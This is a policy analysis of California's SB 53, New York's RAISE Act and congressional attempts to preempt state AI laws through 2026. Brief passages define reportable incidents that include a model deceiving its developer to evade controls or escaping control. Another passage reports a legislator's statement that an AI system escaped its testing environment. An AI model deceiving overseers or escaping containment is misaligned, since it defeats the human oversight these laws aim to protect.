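AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

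The law's main requirement is that each large developer write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It must also cover models used only internally. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and if it involves weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

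The state sets no standard for any of this. A company could write a framework that promised little, and the attorney general could then punish it only for breaking those promises. That gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The main safeguard is publicity. A company may loosen its rules, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

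With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

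SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, because theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. Harm from one of the catastrophic risks also counts. The only incident that counts without harm to anybody is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 would not by itself require a report.

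The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

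The maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from a large frontier developer. For the smallest company in that group, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Every covered developer | Large developers | Kept |
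| CalCompute | Planned | Planned, if the legislature pays for it | Kept |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million of revenue | Changed |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency could change the number of operations | A state department recommends changes to the legislature | Weakened |
| Risk assessment | Required before release, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Summaries of assessments made under the company's own framework | Weakened |
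| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to wait for harm | Smaller, but available earlier |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
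| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | New |

### How the companies responded

SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when it became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists what Wiener had given up "to address opposition concerns". He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. He also limited several kinds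 of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Another concession preempted local law by barring California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Even after these changes, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association would have dropped their opposition in return for further amendments, though the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate's list of opponents, checked on 9 September, contains eight business associations and no AI developers. Developers may still have objected, because a company can oppose a bill through its trade association without doing so under its own name.

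The supporters' list has nearly 50 names. It includes small research groups worried about catastrophic risk, but also the California Democratic Party, the state's federation of labour unions and the University of California, which stood to host CalCompute.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. The company repeated that it preferred federal rules, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In 2024 it had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047.

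In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI had asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature granted only a small part of this. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of California's, but only for incident reports and only if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

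### Why Newsom signed

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The next day the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A year earlier the Senate had approved the final text of SB 1047 by 30 to 9. The milder bill therefore won 11 more votes than SB 1047 in the Assembly but gained none in the Senate. Wiener had always had a majority in both houses but needed the governor's signature, and his concessions make most sense as an attempt to get it.

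This time the governor's office helped shape the bill. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". In 2024 Wiener had complained that the governor's staff would not engage with him. The announcement also includes a statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes that SB 53 moved California towards the principles in their report. Newsom could now point to the approval of Li, whom opponents of SB 1047 had quoted against Wiener.

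Newsom said he signed SB 53 mainly because rules would build public trust without holding back the industry, and because the federal government had failed to pass any. His office repeated the figure for leading AI companies in California that he had cited at the start of his earlier veto message. The industry's size had not changed his mind, but SB 53 threatened the industry much less than the bill he had vetoed.

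Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, which is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and it reserves the main duties for companies with large revenues. The committee's analysis lists the exclusion of models below the computing threshold among the concessions to opponents. The legislature admitted in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Newsom could fairly answer that a disclosure law is less likely to reassure people falsely because it doesn't certify anything as safe, but he didn't draw that distinction in 2024. The lower cost to the companies and the political cover his experts gave him explain his change of mind better than the choice of threshold does.

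### The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is much closer to SB 1047. It covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. They would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep detailed records of their tests and adopt appropriate safeguards. Section 1421 forbade them to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage.

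Bores and Gounardes had learned from the arguments in California, and left out a shutdown requirement, a new agency and any right for private citizens to sue. A developer would be responsible for harm done by someone else only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. The bill would also have covered "distilled" models that cost more than $5 million in computing power. In knowledge distillation, a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. The clause was aimed at companies such as China's DeepSeek.

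### What Hochul changed

Unlike Newsom, a New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. The governor then signs the original, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill containing the agreed "chapter amendments". No rule forces them to keep the promise, but no legislature has broken one, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Hochul has demanded such changes to about one in seven bills sent to her, more than any previous governor.

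This arrangement favours an organised opponent. Legislators had voted for the strict version in June, in public, where supporters could watch. The bill did not reach Hochul until December, so companies had half a year to lobby one person, and the bargaining over the final text was private. Environmental lobbyists had found decades earlier that they tended to lose under such conditions.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and start-ups urged major changes and suggested copying SB 53 more closely. In the second week of December, Hochul drafted a rewrite that replaced the whole bill with SB 53's text, almost word for word. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into a copy of SB 53* describes the pressure on her. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation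 in New York. In the week of the rewrite, a super PAC funded by the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen Hochul's draft guessed that the super PAC had frightened her.

That guess is weak evidence because it came from an anonymous source who disliked the rewrite, and Hochul had also received money from the other side. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said the draft went further than New York's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked, since the group preferred the RAISE Act's wording in some places. If so, Hochul was not simply passing on the group's demands. She may have found it easier to defend a text that another Democratic governor had already signed than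 to judge a new one within days of her deadline.

Supporters of the RAISE Act tried to show Governor Hochul that voters cared about it. In Tech Oversight's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), parents urged her to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. They warned that young people would "be first to bear the consequences" of unsafe systems, and gave the example of chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. The letter was moving, but the bill was about disasters with a hundred or more victims and would have done little about a chatbot that harmed one child. As with the actors who had campaigned for SB 1047, the supporters with the most persuasive stories were worried about harms that the bill was not designed to address.

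According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators won back some of their bill before Hochul signed it on 19 December. Her draft had at first looked like a final offer.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in Hochul's draft |
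| Models with an unreasonable risk | Companies may not deploy them | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, starting when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened |
| Incidents that only show an increased risk | Reportable | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
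| Special rule for distilled models | Yes | No | No |

The revenue test exempts a company from the safety framework requirement if it has raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but has not yet sold much. Such a company might be under more pressure than an established one to release quickly. It still has to publish the short report and disclose incidents.

In the message she issued with her signature, Hochul defended her changes by objecting that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She was right that some of the language was vague, since "appropriate" safeguards and "unreasonable" risk leave much for a court to interpret. But vagueness is a reason to define those duties more precisely, and the agreement removed them altogether.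 Her objection also does not seem to justify lowering the fines.

### The amending law

Gounardes introduced the promised second bill on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the text of the RAISE Act but keeps its name. The drafters followed SB 53 so closely that the new text also lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, but they left out California's whistleblower rules and CalCompute.

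Some of the differences make New York's law stronger. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each risk, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports. The office can make rules to carry out the act and may consider requiring more disclosure, a power no California agency has under SB 53. Large developers must register with the office, renew every two years and pay its running costs. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary.

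The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By mid-November 2026 the department had opened registration, and New York's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a similar law, the third such state law by the count in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

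Gounardes called the final RAISE Act "the strongest law in the country". Berman and Oberfield, writing a few days after the signing, thought it went no further in substance than California's law. They are nearly right about the duties it imposes. Its faster reporting requirement and rulemaking power could matter a good deal, but only if the new office uses them.

### A public victory, a bargain or a cheap concession?

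One can read these laws as a victory that policy entrepreneurs won for an unorganised public. Wiener and Bores worked for years on bills whose benefits nobody in particular would notice. They had rich opponents, but both governors eventually signed a bill. The working group's report did not oblige anyone to legislate, so without Wiener it might not have led to a law. Both men also stood to gain personally, as Wilson's account of such entrepreneurs would predict, and Bores made the RAISE Act part of his public reputation.

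There is less evidence that the public itself played a part. Neither campaign had a scandal like General Motors' spying on Ralph Nader, and there is no sign that either governor feared losing an election over the issue. Within days of her deadline, Hochul struck out a ban on releasing dangerous models, and the ban did not come back. That would have been risky if voters had been watching closely. Both bills lost all the provisions that limited what companies could do, rather than what they could keep secret.

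Alternatively, Wiener may have won by dividing the industry, which would turn entrepreneurial politics into interest-group politics. California offers some support for this explanation. Anthropic backed the bill while the trade associations opposed it, and the higher revenue threshold gave smaller developers less reason to oppose it. Unions and the state university also supported the bill. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the last amendments, so its public support cannot have caused the concessions in them. The endorsement may have mattered more to Newsom, who had not yet decided whether to sign the bill and could now say that a leading Californian developer wanted it.

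For these laws to count as interest-group politics, some group must also have stood to make a concentrated gain. Anthropic probably gained only a small advantage from a law that resembled its own practices, and the university would get a computing cluster only if the legislature later funded it. In New York, the industry seems to have been mostly united. The companies and start-ups that lobbied Hochul asked for much the same thing, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

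Most of the evidence that SB 53 placed little burden on companies comes from its supporters. The bill's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks. Supporters had a motive to play down the burden while they were waiting for Newsom's signature, but the bill's text supports their claim about its main duty, which is to publish such a framework. Anthropic needed less than three months to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

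Still, a promise is a heavier burden when a company can't withdraw it. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework, and gives employees who notice a way to report it. It also added new obligations to report incidents and send the state quarterly summaries. The trade associations presumably also worried that a legislature that had required a safety plan might later pass a bill deciding what should be in it.

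A company could dislike SB 53 in California and recommend its wording in New York without having changed its mind, because the alternatives were different. The industry's associations opposed SB 53 in California, where the alternative was no law at all. In New York, the industry was comparing it with the RAISE Act. SB 53 was due to take effect in January 2026, so the companies would have to obey it whatever Hochul did. A New York copy would add little beyond another attorney general who could fine them, and one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing it and a veto.

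The two laws' low cost to companies therefore explains most of what they contain, and both are lenient in the way Peltzman's model predicts. But it doesn't explain why they passed, because companies that already published safety plans didn't need a statute, and most of their trade associations didn't want one. The persistence of Wiener and Bores better explains why the laws passed, and in California it helped that the governor had promised to act.

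New York's 72-hour deadline is the clearest case of legislators winning something back from the industry. According to Berman and Oberfield, "strong efforts" to extend it to 15 days failed. Hochul had her own reasons to want a deal after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December. When she signed the RAISE Act eight days later, she wrote on X that Washington did not care about protecting people from AI and that she did. That would have been hard to say after a veto, which probably helped Bores and Gounardes get better terms.

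## Why has Congress not overridden state AI laws?

Since May 2025, AI companies and the Trump administration have tried repeatedly to get Congress to override state AI laws. By December 2026 they had not succeeded. Preemption resembles client politics, in which supporters do best when they act quickly and attract little attention, so one might have expected it to be easier for them than stopping a safety bill.

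Supporters have reason to attach preemption of state AI laws to a bill that members feel they must pass, so that members don't have to vote on it separately. Each week the bill is delayed gives someone another chance to find the clause and explain it. Opponents don't need to match AI companies' money if they can get the clause into the news and force a separate vote.

### The ten-year moratorium

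The first attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. A short section would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and later admitted that she had not known the section was there. According to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025), she then warned that she would vote against the whole bill if the Senate left the moratorium in. Party leaders had to take her seriously because the bill had passed the House by a single vote.

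Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it. A budget bill suited the moratorium's supporters because Senate rules exempt such bills from the usual 60-vote requirement, but the same rules require every provision to affect the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

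Tying the moratorium to broadband funding created new opponents. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the condition applied to $500 million of new funding, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk. Some Republicans who might have ignored a clause about AI were protective of their states' internet grants, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025).

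Cantwell spent June publicising the moratorium clause. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release about her campaign, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents. Inside Privacy reports that state legislators from all 50 states also opposed it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) estimated that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures.

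Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had the most influence on the result of the moratorium vote. Her state has a large music industry, and in 2024 it had passed a law against unauthorised AI copies of a performer's voice. She also wanted federal protection for children online before Congress took any power from the states. The Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act as part of a package in July 2024, but it died in the House, where Republican leaders opposed it (Tech Policy Press). At a hearing a few months after the vote, she said states had stepped in on copyright because "Congress has proven incapable" of protecting creative work (Roll Call, 2025).

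At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn abandoned it a day later and joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to delete the moratorium. Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, it did not need 60 votes to pass. But senators can demand votes on an almost unlimited number of amendments to such bills, so its opponents were guaranteed a separate vote. The vote took place on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), and the Senate deleted the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just decided not to seek re-election, voted to keep it, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports.

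Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to delete his own moratorium once he had lost. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, only four of the 53 Republicans were needed to defeat it, and Blackburn and Collins already opposed it. After Blackburn withdrew her support, the other Republicans had little reason to vote to keep an unpopular clause that was going to fail.

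### The defence bill

The second attempt lasted about two weeks. On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders might add preemption to the defence bill that Congress passes every year (article reproduced in Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Negotiators from the two chambers settle most of that bill's final text in private, and members then usually vote on the whole package, so a late addition could avoid the kind of separate vote that had defeated the moratorium.

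David Sacks led this push, with support from Trump and Republican leaders in Congress. According to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. But Quartz names Anthropic among the companies that had objected to the summer's moratorium.

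Because Scalise had announced the plan, its opponents could respond before there was any text. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, called it "AI amnesty". The Washington Stand reports that more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress and that the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the plan. The California Attorney General (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on 21 November, and members of Congress sent their own letter five days later (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, also credits parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

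Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the companies had "activated a movement that clapped back", according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025). His group belonged to that movement, so he had reason to credit it. Members of the defence committees in both chambers had also resisted, probably because they did not want a quarrel about AI to delay their bill. Their resistance might have been enough without the letters.

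Both failures show a weakness of hiding a measure in a must-pass bill, which is that the other people involved care more about the bill than the measure. Greene could threaten the president's tax plan, and the defence committees could refuse to risk a year's work on their bill.

### The executive order

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to a summary by the consultancy FGS Global (2025), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge such laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes how the administration also threatened to withhold federal money and directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and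 Utah. The order exempted state laws on child safety, which had been one of Blackburn's main concerns in the summer.

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, which stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress displaces it. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument while contesting every preemption measure since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The president's order did not stop New York or Illinois from adopting laws for frontier developers. It may have had more effect in Republican states, whose politicians depend more on the president's goodwill, but this is hard to confirm because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

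### From hiding to bargaining

In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer something in return, though not much. On 20 March the White House published a framework for national legislation and asked Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Under the framework, Congress would override state laws on developers' liability and would not create a new regulator. The industry praised it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom the framework.

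On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws about how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

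In exchange, large developers would have had federal duties much like those in SB 53. The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold and the same definition of a catastrophe, 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But it was stricter than SB 53 on penalties and audits. Companies could have owed up to $1 million a day for violations, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. They would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California's legislature had dropped audits from SB 53.

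Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Carson said it would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had already begun running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, so her voters would hear about her position. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states.

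Obernolte and Trahan responded in July with a narrower preemption bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. This answered the main objection of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now backs the bill, according to a release from Trahan's office. Some safety groups also approved. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it "the strongest federal frontier bill to date" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledged progress but still wanted changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

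Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating a different exchange with Blackburn. In return for preemption, it would support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised digital copies of performers, and mandatory age checks, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* says the preemption would have lasted three years. This plan fits Cameron's advice to split an opposing coalition, since musicians and child-safety campaigners had been among Blackburn's reasons for defeating the moratorium. Blackburn also wanted Trump's endorsement in her run for the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* suggests this as a motive.

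Meta dropped its opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act in mid-June, after reports that the White House would combine the act with preemption. This account comes from Fight for the Future, a campaign group that opposes the act, quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway*. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Meta valued preemption enough to accept rules it had resisted.

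The exchange ran into trouble within weeks. According to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, even to get a federal law they wanted. The Senate's version of the act would require online platforms to take reasonable steps against harmful design, a duty the House version left out. White House officials also disagreed with one another about how many state laws to override. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, saw little room in the calendar and may have preferred to wait, since his party expected to gain seats in November. Fortune (2026) noted that in August more than 250 state lawmakers were again on record against preemption. Congress went into the election without passing any of these bills.

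### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption say they are defending a diffuse interest too. A company usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily make fifty versions of it, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rule for everyone. A Texan may pay more for a product, or be unable to get it, because of a law passed in Sacramento by legislators she cannot vote out. Adam Thierer, a leading advocate of preemption, often makes this argument with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, and Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* lists their article "No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy".

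When the Senate voted, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more bills were pending, by Reason's count. Most state bills never pass, so the number pending is a poor guide to what companies will have to obey. How seriously state laws conflict depends on the kind of law. California's and New York's frontier safety laws conflict little because they share most of their text. The case for uniformity is stronger where states disagree about who is liable when an AI product harms someone, because a developer cannot satisfy contradictory rules by filing an additional report.

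The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, so Congress can set a single national rule for AI. Courts are less likely to impose one. They can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mainly affected farmers in other states. The companies therefore have a stronger legal basis for asking Congress to act than Trump's task force has for its lawsuits.

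Technology companies also argue that state rules slow American progress and help Chinese competitors. This is hard to believe about a requirement to publish a safety plan, since most large developers had already written one, but it is more plausible about broad liability or dozens of separate approval processes. S&P Global (2025) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 53, estimated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Any such estimate depends on what laws the states would otherwise have passed, which nobody knows.

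The arguments for one national rule do not support the original moratorium, which would have overridden state rules without setting a national one. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). Writing for the think tank TechFreedom, Jung (2026) concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding the states would take a bipartisan compromise.

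The harder disagreement is about what happens after Congress sets a standard. Because AI changes quickly and Congress seldom revises its laws, a federal rule that forbids states to go further could stay in place long after it has become inadequate. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* adds that moving the decision to Washington favours the companies, which have more influence there than a state's residents do. The three-year limit in the June draft partly addressed this concern, because states would have regained their powers unless Congress held another public vote to renew the ban.

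### Did the public win, or did state officials?

State officials, unlike their residents, had a concentrated interest in stopping preemption, because it would have taken away powers they were using. They also have direct access to their state's members of Congress, who often share their party and donors. In 2025 this mattered most among Republicans, as 17 of the party's 27 governors opposed the moratorium. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls preemption the Republicans' biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states were passing their own rules and members of Congress from those states were reluctant to override them.

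Other opponents also had concentrated interests. Musicians wanted to keep control of their voices, and unions wanted to protect jobs. Child-safety groups had worked for years on particular state laws and did not want to lose them. Because so many organised groups stood to lose, the fight looked more like what Wilson called interest-group politics than client politics.

The concessions made in 2026 fit the same pattern. When Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their bill in July, they dropped preemption of the state laws that organised groups cared about most, on children, privacy and consumers. They kept preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk, whose potential victims are the least organised. The June draft had also allowed state attorneys general to enforce the new federal standards, a useful offer because 40 of them had opposed the moratorium. Preempting the catastrophic risk laws would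 not necessarily leave residents worse off, because the bill would replace those laws with federal rules that include independent audits. Some safety groups supported the bill for that reason.

Still, state officials would have had less influence if voters had been indifferent or hostile. Blackburn was about to run for statewide office, and defending children and musicians from technology companies was a good position to run on. By Arnold's reasoning, she and her colleagues only had to think that voters might punish them for supporting preemption, and Cantwell's campaign made that easier to imagine. State officials and other organised groups probably defeated preemption, using an argument that the public found easy to accept. The public cannot always count on state officials for help, however, because they have a stake in defending their powers whether or not a particular law is good.

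### Congress in December 2026

Several incidents in the summer increased legislators' interest in federal rules. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in September some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Trahan and fellow Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders the same week. The leaders did not bring a safety bill to a final vote before the election.

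On 19 November, Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy stressed that it would leave room for Utah, one of the states the White House had pressed to drop AI legislation. The bill would also go further than SB 53 or the final RAISE Act by giving the federal government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

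| | Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on catastrophic risk | Federal law replaces them for three years | Federal law replaces them | States may keep or pass stricter ones |
| Other state AI laws | Federal law overrides those on developing models, but not those on using them | States keep child safety, privacy, consumer protection and purchasing | States may keep or pass stricter ones |
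| Main duties for developers | Published safety plans, audits twice a year | Risk plans, independent audits, incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks |

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, when they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them will then have little chance of passing. Until then, Republicans control the agenda and could again try to use the defence bill to pass a ban, as they did in the last weeks of the 2025 session.

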